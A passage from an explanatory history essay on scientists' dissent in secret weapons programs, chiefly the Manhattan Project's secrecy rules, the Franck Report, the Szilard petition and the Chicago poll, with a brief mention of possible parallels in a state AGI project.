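# Scientist dissent inside secret state weapons programs and what it achieved

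## What can a scientist inside a secret weapons program know, say and refuse?

Since the 1940s, several states have relied on scientists to develop new weapons in programs hidden from their own public. Some of those scientists came to object to what the state had decided to build, test or use. Dissent from inside means an objection to a state decision by someone with authorized access to the secret program involved.

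The best-documented cases of dissent concern nuclear weapons. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by scientists in Chicago, urged the United States not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. Four years later the government's senior science advisers opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later opposed his government's tests. Similar objections could arise in a state-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

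The weapons of 1945 were fission bombs, which get their energy from splitting heavy atoms. Each split frees neutrons that split more atoms, and the reaction becomes an explosion if enough uranium-235 or plutonium comes together fast enough. General Leslie Groves expected each bomb to equal between 5,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). A hydrogen bomb, also called the Super or a thermonuclear weapon, uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms. It is far more powerful. The first full-scale American test, in 1952, released as much energy as about ten million tons of TNT.

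### Who ran the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and its security practices became a template for secret American programs during the Cold War and after, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein puts peak employment at 125,310 and estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Most of them built or ran factories. In April 1945 Groves counted about 79,000 construction workers and operators at the Clinton works in Tennessee, which separated uranium-235, but only 6,100 people at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago researched plutonium production.

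President Franklin Roosevelt headed the chain of command until his death in April 1945, when Harry Truman succeeded him. A small group that included the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, advised on broad policy. A Military Policy Committee sat below this group, and from September 1942 Groves, an Army engineer, ran the whole project on the committee's behalf. Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, chaired the committee, with James Conant, the president of Harvard, as his alternate. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, Bush hoped that the committee would give scientists better access to decisions. It gave that access to Bush and Conant, who were science administrators, but physicists at the bench still worked under a director and a general.

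The laboratory directors were civilians with two duties. The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) made the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer responsible for reaching the committee's goals at Los Alamos as early as possible and for the secrecy of his civilian staff and their families. An objection at Los Alamos would therefore first reach a man who answered to his superiors for both.

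A scientist who wanted to reach the person deciding how to use the bomb in July 1945 would have had trouble working out who that was. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, says that fewer than a dozen people had a say in how the country would use it. Groves listed only seven members of Congress who knew the project's general purpose. Roosevelt had allowed them to know so that Congress could fund the project without exposing the secret. It is still hard to say who decided what. Most historians assume that Truman saw the final order to drop the bombs, but Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history*, that he had seen no contemporary evidence of it. Stimson and Marshall approved the order.

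### Classification, clearance and compartmentalization

*Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (1943) said that the project had to be "even more drastically guarded" than other secret war work, and that its scientists would have to accept special restrictions. The project relied mainly on three practices to protect its secrets.

Classification marks information as secret and limits who may see it. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the Army used four levels by November 1945, from Restricted up to Top Secret. Congress went further in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nearly all information about atomic weapons "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private person, and no official needs to mark it. A dissenter who writes down an argument that draws on how a weapon works may therefore have created a secret document.

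Security clearance is official permission to see secret information, and the state can withdraw it. It was a way to control scientists as much as to check their loyalty. In early 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the main scientists in fission research, because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Vannevar Bush overrode the refusal, as Wellerstein relates in *Documents from Restricted Data*. Bush thought a scientist who already knew the subject was less likely to spread it from inside, under oath and observation, than from outside, and that it might one day be wise to put "practically every physicist in the country" with the relevant background under such control.

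The government also made security exceptions for scientists it needed. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, Groves ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer in July 1943, regardless of what the Army's files held about his Communist associations, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". The government revoked his clearance in 1954, when it had other physicists to turn to.

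Compartmentalization limits each person to the secrets needed for their own task. Groves called it "the very heart of security". His staff divided employees into small teams and barred each team from discussing the others' work. At one Tennessee plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making. Senior officials kept secrets from each other too. Conant told the interviewer Groueff that the man who shared his office did not know of Conant's involvement with the bomb. Quist notes that civilian science administrators had adopted the principle in 1940, two years before the Army took over, to convince the military that professors could keep secrets.

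How much a scientist knew depended on where he worked. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* reports that Oppenheimer won a weekly colloquium at Los Alamos, over Groves's complaints, where staff scientists could discuss the laboratory's problems. Exchange between laboratories was more restricted. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Compton agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other, and they excluded military weapons and the schedules of various developments. A chemist at Chicago's Met Lab could therefore understand fission thoroughly and still not officially know when a bomb would be ready.

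The need-to-know rule also kept from scientists most of the information that bears on a decision to use a weapon. A chemist did not need intelligence on the Japanese cabinet to purify plutonium. Officials could always answer an objection by citing facts that the objector had not seen and could not check. Need-to-know rules can also keep pertinent information from officials, and Quist counts the resulting wrong decisions as one of the harms of secrecy.

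### Five ways to object

A scientist who objects can send a memorandum through the official channel, organize colleagues, advise from an official committee, refuse the work or leave, or tell outsiders. People often combine these, and secrecy interferes with each in a different way.

A scientist can object through the official channel, the approved route to the person who decides. A memorandum sent this way breaks no rule and can include secret facts that would be illegal to publish in a newspaper. But anyone along the route can hold it back, and its author, who has no "need to know" what happened next, may never find out. The last chapter of the Smyth Report, the government's own history of the project (*General Summary*, Nuclear Weapon Archive), assured readers in August 1945 that the scientists' conclusions had gone to "the highest authorities". Wellerstein judges that people in power never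 took the Chicago proposals seriously. Both accounts can be true, since a paper can reach an office without anyone there considering it. Personal access did not guarantee success either. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued in 1944 that continued secrecy was a mistake and that only openness between countries could prevent an arms race. He met both Roosevelt and Winston Churchill and, in Wellerstein's account, persuaded neither.

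Organizing colleagues shows officials that more than one person objects. But it requires people to talk to each other, which compartmentalization prevents. Los Alamos scientists could visit other sites only with Oppenheimer's authority and the security office's approval, and from December 1943 censors read their private mail. A petition also gives the authorities a list of names, and Compton's trouble with the Navy suggests how such a list could harm the people on it. When the physicist Leo Szilard asked Edward Teller, a colleague at Los Alamos, to sign a petition in July 1945, Teller declined and sent Oppenheimer a copy of his answer. Teller did not think it was his place to object to how the military used the bomb. He felt entitled to pursue only one cause, lifting the secrecy around the broad issues.

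Members of an official committee escape some of these limits, because the state gives them the facts and asks for their opinion. In May 1945 an Interim Committee met to advise Stimson on the use of the bomb and on postwar policy, with Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence as its scientific advisers. Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The group discussed the idea over lunch and rejected it, according to *The Manhattan Project*, partly because the bomb might fail and partly because a warning would remove the shock. An adviser like Lawrence gets a hearing that no petitioner gets. But officials appoint him and usually choose the question he answers, and he cannot tell his colleagues how the argument went.

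Refusing to work or leaving withdraws labor, so its effect depends on how easily the program can continue without the people who object. Departures were common on the Manhattan Project. At the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State, average monthly turnover among construction workers was 20 percent, by Wellerstein's figures. Goldberg (1995) argues in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' contribution as crucial but as only one of many critical components. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, largely in disgust at the secrecy rules, and the work went on. Younger men who left also risked being drafted, because their military deferments depended on their laboratory jobs. And someone who quits a secret program cannot explain why in public, so outsiders learn little from the resignation.

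Refusal had more force before scientists joined. Groves had planned to commission the Los Alamos scientists as officers. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists whom Oppenheimer badly wanted, objected to working in a military laboratory, and he had trouble recruiting others for the same reason. Groves gave way, promising that the laboratory would remain civilian through 1943, and he never commissioned the staff. He needed the recruits, and they had not yet committed themselves. But they were bargaining over their own working conditions, which Groves could concede much more easily than a change in what the bomb was for.

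Scientists who disclose their objections to outsiders can reach people able to put pressure on the program, but secrecy rules exist to prevent such disclosure. *Secrecy* quotes the sociologist Edward Shils, whose definition of secrecy includes both the obligation to withhold knowledge and the threat of "sanctions for disclosure". The Manhattan Project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, but the National Counterintelligence Center attributes most of the leaks to carelessness or ignorance, so the number doesn't measure protest.

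A scientist who wanted to tell the public would have struggled to find anyone able to use the information. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every American editor and broadcaster to keep silent about atomic energy, and Army censors checked some 370 newspapers. In Congress, Representative Albert Engel of Michigan heard rumors of the project and threatened in February 1945 to fight its budget openly, but Stimson and a fellow congressman talked him out of it by promising a site visit. Two insiders, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union. That was espionage, which differs from dissent because a spy raises no objection with the government making the decision.

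### Judging what an objection achieved

Whether dissent "succeeded" is too crude a question, and sociologists who study protest movements have largely stopped asking it in that form. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) notes that challengers can fail in their stated aim and still win a good deal, and that results that favor their side can have other causes. The paper covers movements that mobilize ordinary citizens, which scientists in secret programs cannot do, but both points apply to these scientists too.

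In an invented case, a chemist in a secret program learns that the state will test a bomb on a remote atoll in June. She calculates that the wind will carry fallout to an inhabited island, and in March she writes to the program's director asking him to cancel the test. Her memo could have four outcomes.

| Outcome | Definition | The chemist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed decision | The state did something different on the question the dissenters raised, and their action is a documented cause | The director cancels the test and cites her memorandum |
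| Altered execution | The decision stood, but its timing, safety or manner changed because of the dissent | The director waits until September for safer winds, because of her figures |
| Later influence | The dissent failed at the time but shaped a later law, treaty or institution | The test takes place in June, and ten years later negotiators use her figures to write a treaty limit |
| No traceable effect | The record shows no change that anyone can credit to the dissent | The test takes place in September, because the bomb was late |

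Two of these rows look the same to the chemist, because in both she asked for a cancellation and got a delay. They differ in what would have happened if she had written nothing. If the bomb could not have been ready before September anyway, she changed nothing, even if the director read her memorandum and fully agreed with it.

Nobody can rerun the year without her, so a historian has to look for evidence that fits one explanation and not the other. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts such evidence by how much it can prove. A claim must pass a "hoop" test to survive. The claim that her memorandum caused the delay fails if the director postponed the bomb test before he received it. If he postponed it afterwards, the claim remains possible but unproven. A "smoking gun", such as minutes in which the director gives her figures as his reason, confirms a claim, but its absence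 does not refute it. A "straw in the wind", such as a colleague's recollection that people were worried about fallout, only makes a claim more or less likely. "Doubly decisive" evidence, the rarest kind, confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. An example might be an engineer's certificate that the bomb was ready in May, together with an order that names her memorandum as the only reason to wait. Explanations can also work together, as Collier acknowledged in a later addendum, and a slightly late bomb may have made the director more willing to listen.

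Secret programs leave poor evidence for these tests. Groves had his reports to the President handed back after delivery so that a single file held them all, and much persuasion happened in conversations like the one over lunch in May 1945. Wellerstein suspects that historians have often filled such gaps with whatever would make sense in retrospect. "No traceable effect" therefore means that the surviving records show no effect, and newly released papers can change that conclusion.

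## What did the Chicago scientists argue in the Franck Report, and who answered it?

In June 1945, seven scientists at Chicago's Met Lab wrote the Franck Report, which warned that the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself for long, and that a dangerous arms race would follow unless countries controlled the weapon together. People with much better access had already given Roosevelt, Churchill and Stimson this warning. The Franck Report also argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would damage the trust needed for any agreement on joint control.

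### Earlier warnings

According to *The Manhattan Project*, Bohr knew that the Soviet Union had known about the project since 1942 and was convinced that it would do everything it could to catch up. In May, Bohr (1944) warned the Prime Minister in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* that the bomb would change relations and competition between countries. Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter, who had been in contact with Bohr, took similar worries to Roosevelt.

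Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, recorded on September 19 that the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb "is not accepted". Officials treated Bohr's policy argument as a security question. The two leaders ordered enquiries into his activities to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Four days later, Vannevar Bush and Groves discussed how Bohr had come to know Frankfurter. Bush (1944), in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, wrote that he and Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters.

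Bush told Stimson on September 25 that he was "much disturbed" that Roosevelt had negotiated postwar atomic relations with Britain without the Americans who had studied the subject. Bush recorded that the only technical adviser in the room had been Churchill's adviser, Lord Cherwell. On September 30 Bush and Conant sent Stimson a memorandum warning that secrecy would not protect the country for long and that other nations might race to build the bomb. It called for international inspections and raised the possibility of hydrogen bombs. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, notes that the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg trace the memorandum to Bush and Conant's alarm at Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly.

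Stimson was not yet sure, so Bush looked for a way to discuss the problem without mentioning the bomb. In October he proposed a free international exchange of research on biological warfare as an "entering wedge". He reasoned that if biologists everywhere talked openly, a country working in secret would probably give itself away. Wellerstein (2012), in *Biological Warfare*, finds this too optimistic, because a state can run a secret program and still send its scientists to conferences.

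By the following spring Stimson had changed his mind. In *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), he told Truman on April 25 that the United States almost certainly could not remain the only country with the bomb indefinitely. Groves, who briefed Truman at the same meeting, concluded instead in *Atomic Fission Bombs* (1945) that the country would be much safer if it continued to lead in atomic weapons.

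In May 1945 Leo Szilard, who lacked Bohr's fame and Bush's official position, took a memorandum to James Byrnes, whom Truman had chosen as his next Secretary of State. La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* records only that Szilard did not succeed. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific and technical information, Byrnes wanted the country to push ahead alone, as fast as possible.

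### The Interim Committee decides first

Byrnes also sat on the Interim Committee as Truman's representative. Stimson chaired it, with his assistant George Harrison as alternate. The other members were Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, William Clayton of the State Department and Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy. The committee met eight times, starting on May 9. Four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton's brother Arthur, advised it as the Scientific Panel. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History suggests that the committee set up the Panel partly to appease scientists who were unhappy about military use. But the museum's examples of that discontent, the Franck Report and the Szilard petition, both came after the Panel was formed.

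On May 31 the committee discussed the bomb's likely effect on Japan, what to tell the Soviet Union, and the problem of "undesirable scientists". Members agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses. On June 1 they concluded that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, and Stimson reported this to Truman on June 6.

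Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab, briefed his staff on the committee's findings on June 2. *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes a flurry of activity afterwards. A group chaired by the physicist James Franck, a Nobel laureate, finished its report on June 11, five days after the President had heard the recommendation it argued against. The chemist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the report, and he later credited Franck and Szilard, another member, with its emphasis on not using the bomb.

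### The argument of the Franck Report

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) first considered how the United States might stay safe without an international agreement, and argued that it could not rely on secrecy because the basic facts of nuclear power were common knowledge. British scientists knew nearly everything the Americans did, apart from some engineering processes. Russian scientists had understood the implications in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. Secrecy would also get harder in peacetime, when the project's staff scattered to universities and kept working on related problems.

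Another option was to corner the supply of uranium. Friendly countries controlled the largest known deposits, but Czechoslovakia had old mines outside their control, and the Soviet Union was already mining radium, which occurs in uranium ore. Nobody in Chicago knew how much uranium the Soviets had. The committee thought a country covering a fifth of the world's land very likely had large reserves, and that it was too risky to base national security on the chance that it didn't.

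The Franck Report argued that building more bombs than anyone else would not protect the United States from a surprise attack, and that a country afraid of being outnumbered would be tempted to strike first. Franck and his colleagues calculated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy an area of 500 square miles or more. If no agreement could be reached, the only protection they could see was to scatter American industry and the populations of the big cities across the country, which they admitted would be "staggering" in its difficulty.

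The remaining option was an agreement, which the committee thought every country had reason to want. The obstacle was a lack of trust. If the United States secretly built the bomb and suddenly dropped it on a city, it would find it hard to persuade others that it wanted to abolish the weapon. The committee compared the bomb with poison gas, which the country had stockpiled but not used. Polls showed that Americans would disapprove of using gas even if it shortened the war with Japan.

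The Franck Report proposed revealing the bomb "on the desert or a barren island", in front of representatives of the United Nations, the wartime allies then founding the organization of that name. The United States could then say that it had this weapon, had not used it, and was ready to give it up if others would join in supervising it. The report would still have allowed a later attack on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a particular area.

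The Franck Report was more practical about enforcement than Bush had been in October. It argued that "no paper agreement can be sufficient." Inspectors living at the mines could ration each country's uranium ore, which would be simple but would rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, countries could mine as much as they liked while an international board tracked every pound.

Franck and colleagues finally argued that anyone who thought international control was hopeless had even more reason to oppose early use of the bomb, because it would start an arms race that the United States had good reason to postpone. They expected the country to need five or six years to build a really substantial stockpile, using a new process that would turn common forms of uranium and thorium into bomb material. Until then, they thought it better for other countries to enter the race reluctantly and "on the basis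 of guesswork", without knowing for certain that a bomb would work.

This gave officials different advice about a demonstration depending on whether control was possible. If it was, the government should hold one soon. If it was not, a demonstration might be as harmful as an attack, since either would prove to everyone that the bomb worked. The summary added that waiting could still be a mistake, because the public might not support further research without a demonstration. The advice is consistent, but acting on it required judging the prospects for control, and the committee left that judgment to the government.

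### How good was the forecast?

Franck and colleagues wrote that after the first demonstration of the bomb, other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. Groves had expected the Soviets to take twenty years, according to OSTI. After meeting industrialists on June 1, the Interim Committee estimated that the United States led by three to ten years in production facilities.

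The Chicago estimate was therefore very good, although Soviet scientists had help from Fuchs and Hall that the committee did not anticipate. The estimate for drawing even is harder to judge, because the committee never defined it.

Espionage also weakens the case for delay, because the Soviet government had known of the project for three years. Franck and his colleagues thought the United States could keep its rivals uncertain by not revealing the bomb, but silence would have gained less time than the committee expected.

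The Franck Report badly underestimated the first bombs. The Chicago scientists expected a bomb with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, and they doubted that the early ones, with their "comparatively low efficiency and small size", could break Japan's will to fight. Five weeks after the report, the first test, Trinity, released the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 tons by Groves's estimate. Groves had already given Stimson a range that went that high in April. Compartmentalization between Chicago and Los Alamos probably explains the mistake. An official who had read Groves's figures had a reason to discount what the Chicago scientists said about Japan.

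### The reply

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12 to give it to Stimson in person. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left it with one of Stimson's assistants. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) quotes the covering memorandum that Compton attached. Compton urged Stimson to study the report but complained that the committee had not mentioned "the probable net saving of many lives" if the bomb ended the war. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one.

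As director of the Met Lab, Compton was the official channel for the scientists' objection, but he was also one of the four members of the Scientific Panel that would advise on it. The Panel reported four days later. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), it fairly reported that scientists disagreed, and that those who wanted a demonstration feared military use would harm later negotiations. The Panel itself leaned toward military use, writing that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." It did not mention the argument for delay.

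The Panel's four members ended by saying that they had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised. The Franck Report had said something similar in its preamble. The practical difference between the two groups was that Stimson's committee had asked the Panel for its opinion.

On June 21 the Interim Committee sided with the Panel and confirmed its own earlier advice on using the bomb, but it changed its mind about telling the Soviet Union. On June 6 Stimson had told Truman that the committee wanted to keep the bomb secret until the attack on Japan, and the two men had agreed that Truman would stall if anyone raised the subject at the coming summit. The Panel then recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. Now the committee recommended that Truman tell Stalin at the summit that the United States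 was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. The timing suggests that the Panel's advice had some effect but doesn't prove it, since Stimson and Bush had been thinking about the Soviet Union for months. If the scientists did cause this change, it counts as a small case of altered execution.

It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the Franck Report, but Harrison summarized its basic arguments for him on June 26. Harrison also noted that many scientists wanted to inform Stalin, including some who did not support the report. The Chicago scientists who wrote the report heard nothing. Rabinowitch later remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

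The next objection came from Bard (1945), a member of the Interim Committee. His June 27 *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* proposed that the United States warn Japan two or three days before using the bomb. He suspected that the Japanese government was looking for a way to surrender. American envoys could meet Japanese representatives on the Chinese coast, tell them about the bomb and the Soviet position, and offer any assurances about the Emperor that the President wanted to make. Bard wrote that nobody could estimate the chances of success and that "the only way to find out is to try it out."

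Bard had information and a seat on the Interim Committee, both of which the Chicago scientists lacked, but there is no sign that he changed anything either. Historians disagree about whether he even met with Truman. Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that the two men discussed the proposal and that Truman said he had already examined the question of a warning. Barton Bernstein notes that Bard later denied any such meeting, and that the White House appointment logs support his denial. I think the logs are strong evidence that the meeting didn't happen.

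### Would a demonstration have worked?

Over lunch on May 31, the Interim Committee's members rejected Lawrence's idea of a demonstration. They worried that the bomb might be a dud, that the shock would be lost, and that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the target area.

The Franck Report proposed exploding a bomb on a desert or an uninhabited island under American control. The worries about the plane and the prisoners don't apply to that plan, because they concern a demonstration over Japan announced in advance. The fear of a dud was reasonable in June, but much less so for the plutonium bomb after the Trinity test on July 16, though nobody had tested the uranium design.

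Another objection is that the United States had too few bombs to spare one. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, reproduces the schedule that Harrison cabled to Stimson in July. The uranium bomb and the first plutonium bomb would be ready at almost the same time, around August 6. A second plutonium bomb would follow around August 24, with perhaps three more in September. A demonstration in early August would have left one bomb for immediate use and a wait of two or three weeks for the next. That mattered in the middle of a war, but American troops were not due to land on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, until November 1, so there was time to hold a demonstration and still bomb Japan before an invasion.

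The Panel objected that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and later events support this view. Japan did not surrender immediately after the destruction of Hiroshima on August 6. Emperor Hirohito decided to accept the Allied terms at conferences on August 9 and 14, after the Soviet Union had declared war and a second bomb had destroyed much of Nagasaki. An explosion on an empty island seems very unlikely to have done more.

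The Franck Report recommended a demonstration mainly for its effect on other governments, and did not promise that it would end the war. The Panel mentioned the argument about other governments in one sentence and did not rebut it. Its members were more persuaded by a rival view that military use would itself improve international prospects, presumably by showing people what another war would mean. Neither side had evidence. A demonstration might have made the United States look more trustworthy, but the Soviet government, which already knew about the bomb from its spies, had other reasons for distrust.

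Some officials shared part of the scientists' unease. General Marshall warned on May 29 of the "opprobrium" that might follow an ill-considered use of the bomb, and Stimson told Truman on June 6 that he had doubts about bombing whole cities. Stimson (1947) later called the bombing "our least abhorrent choice" in *Why We Used the Atomic Bomb*.

### What the censors removed

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked for permission to publish the report. Congress was then debating whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy, and the Chicago scientists wanted to show that they had seen the political problems before Hiroshima. The Manhattan Project's officers agreed on condition that he make eight changes. The censored text appeared that May in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which grew out of Franck's committee and which Rabinowitch edited until he died in 1973.

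Some of the changes protected technical information. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, points out that Groves had been secretly trying to buy up the world's thorium, which would explain why the censors deleted the word "thorium". They also changed "a million times" to "a thousand times" in a comparison of the bomb's destructive power with that of a German rocket, probably to avoid hinting at the hydrogen bomb.

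The censors also made changes that had no technical purpose. They cut the report's central claim, that surprise use might destroy the chances of an international agreement, and its closing appeal to treat the bomb as a matter of long-range national policy. They replaced the statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" with a milder phrase about considerations of military tactics. Wellerstein concludes that the motives were mostly political, since Congress and the administration were still working out how to control atomic energy at home and abroad.

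The censors took the most trouble over a sentence warning that early, unannounced use of the bomb "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany". They typed over it with x's and then covered it in ink. It followed the explanation that American scientists had built the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first and use it without scruple. Wellerstein could not find the sentence in any published version. In 2014 he managed to read it in an original copy at the National Archives, though he is not quite certain of the word "nascent".

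## What happened to the Szilard petition, and could it have changed the bombing?

Szilard, who had helped write the Franck Report, next tried to reach the President directly. In early July 1945 officials stopped telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, and he guessed that a bomb test was close. He later recalled that by then he no longer expected to dissuade the government from bombing Japanese cities. He wanted the project's scientists to go on record against the bombing on moral grounds, so he drafted a petition to Truman. It reached Stimson's office five days before Hiroshima, and Truman never saw it.

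### Two versions

The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 3, asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". It called the bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". It also said that American planes were already attacking Japanese cities by methods the American public had condemned when Germany used them on England. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it.

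Szilard sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos the next day. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), he admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small. He pointed out that many of his colleagues blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although protesting would have put those Germans' lives or liberty at risk. He wrote that the scientists risked only the "displeasure" of the people in charge.

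Szilard then rewrote the petition to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated July 17. Its signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted Truman himself to decide, weighing the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard cut the passages about annihilating cities and about the American air raids. He added a warning that rival powers might have atomic bombs after the war, and an argument that America's lead brought with it "the obligation of restraint".

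Compton later wrote that the first version, dated July 3, had called for outright rejection of the bomb and that other scientists had forced Szilard to retreat. In *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, Kirstein (2001) instead finds the two versions strikingly similar, because even the first said that an attack would be unjustified "at least not unless" the United States announced its terms and gave Japan a chance to surrender. Kirstein is right about the reasoning, but the July 17 version added an exception to the closing request in case Japan refused to surrender.

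Seventy people signed the final version, including Szilard, the physicist Eugene Wigner, and Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the laboratory. Historians give slightly different totals, partly because the signatures were spread over nine copies. Twenty of the signers were research assistants or had "junior" in their job titles, and at least twelve worked in biology or health. Franck and Rabinowitch did not sign.

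### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Wigner took the petition to the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where many scientists agreed with its aim but preferred their own wording. On July 13, eighteen of them signed a version with a new ending, which called for "convincing warnings" that Japan would face a new weapon if it refused to surrender. At least 67 people signed a second statement, which recommended that the United States describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it "without restriction". Gest recounts in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that he found his own signature on the second statement in the National Archives decades later. Both Oak Ridge texts went further than Szilard, who had not asked for any warning about the bomb itself.

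According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), military authorities at Oak Ridge stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. Two employees, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, argued in a "counterpetition" that Szilard had endangered the project's security and that future generations would come to see the bomb as an everyday weapon. Parker had written to Compton on July 16 that a victory won with such a weapon would help tame the Russians.

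The petition failed at Los Alamos. Teller later told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating it, and that he was ashamed of having listened. But in 1945 Teller had presented the same reasons to Szilard as his own, and the historian Martin Sherwin found evidence that Teller and Oppenheimer had never disagreed about the petition. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes the laboratory at that time as being in a race against the clock. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, thought the petition was a good idea but believed the military had made its decision long before.

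### The Chicago poll

Compton also asked Farrington Daniels, who directed the Chicago laboratory under him, to poll the staff. Daniels (1945) explained in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he gave eight section chiefs a secret extract from Compton's letter. The section chiefs showed five options to members of their groups, who each put the number of their choice in an envelope. Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division. About two-thirds of the remaining academic staff, 150 people, voted.

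| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way to bring a prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
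| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The vote almost certainly took place on July 12, 1945, before the Trinity test of July 16, so the voters could not yet know that the bomb worked. The printed memorandum dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but July 18 was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the vote before the test, and the last Thursday before the test was July 12. Someone probably misread the 2 in "12" as an 8.

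People have drawn opposite conclusions from this poll because option 2 is ambiguous. "A military demonstration in Japan" could mean dropping one bomb on a military target, or even a city, and then pausing. It could also mean exploding a bomb where it would harm few people. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, a deputy of Groves, took it the first way, added options 1 and 2, and concluded that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News & World Report* added options 2 and 3 in 1960 and found 72 percent in favor of a demonstration first. Mitchell, in *On July 4, 1945*, puts support for "a demonstration shot only" at over 80 percent. That figure requires adding options 2, 3 and 4, but only the 16 people who chose option 4 wanted a demonstration and nothing more.

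Some findings don't depend on what option 2 meant. The first three options eventually allowed full military use, and 131 of the 150 voters chose one of them. But 127 voters rejected option 1, the closest to the government's plan. Even those who understood option 2 as an attack on a city wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before full use, and the government planned no such pause. Nichols was therefore wrong to cite the poll as support for "the present plans". The poll can't show how many people agreed with Szilard's final petition, because none of the options mentioned surrender terms.

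### From Szilard to a secret file

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to send the petition through the official channel, and he reluctantly agreed. Manhattan Project officials then passed it up the chain of command while the order to drop the bomb was going through the Army.

| Date in 1945 | The petition | The bombing |
|---|---|---|
| July 19 | Szilard gives the signed sheets to Compton | Truman is at the Potsdam summit in Germany |
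| July 24 | Compton writes his assessment for Nichols | General Thomas Handy, the acting Army chief of staff, cables a draft strike order to Marshall at Potsdam |
| July 25 | Nichols sends the papers to Groves | Marshall reports that Stimson has approved the order, and Handy signs it |
| August 1 | Groves's office delivers the papers to Stimson's office | The bombers need clear weather after about August 3 |
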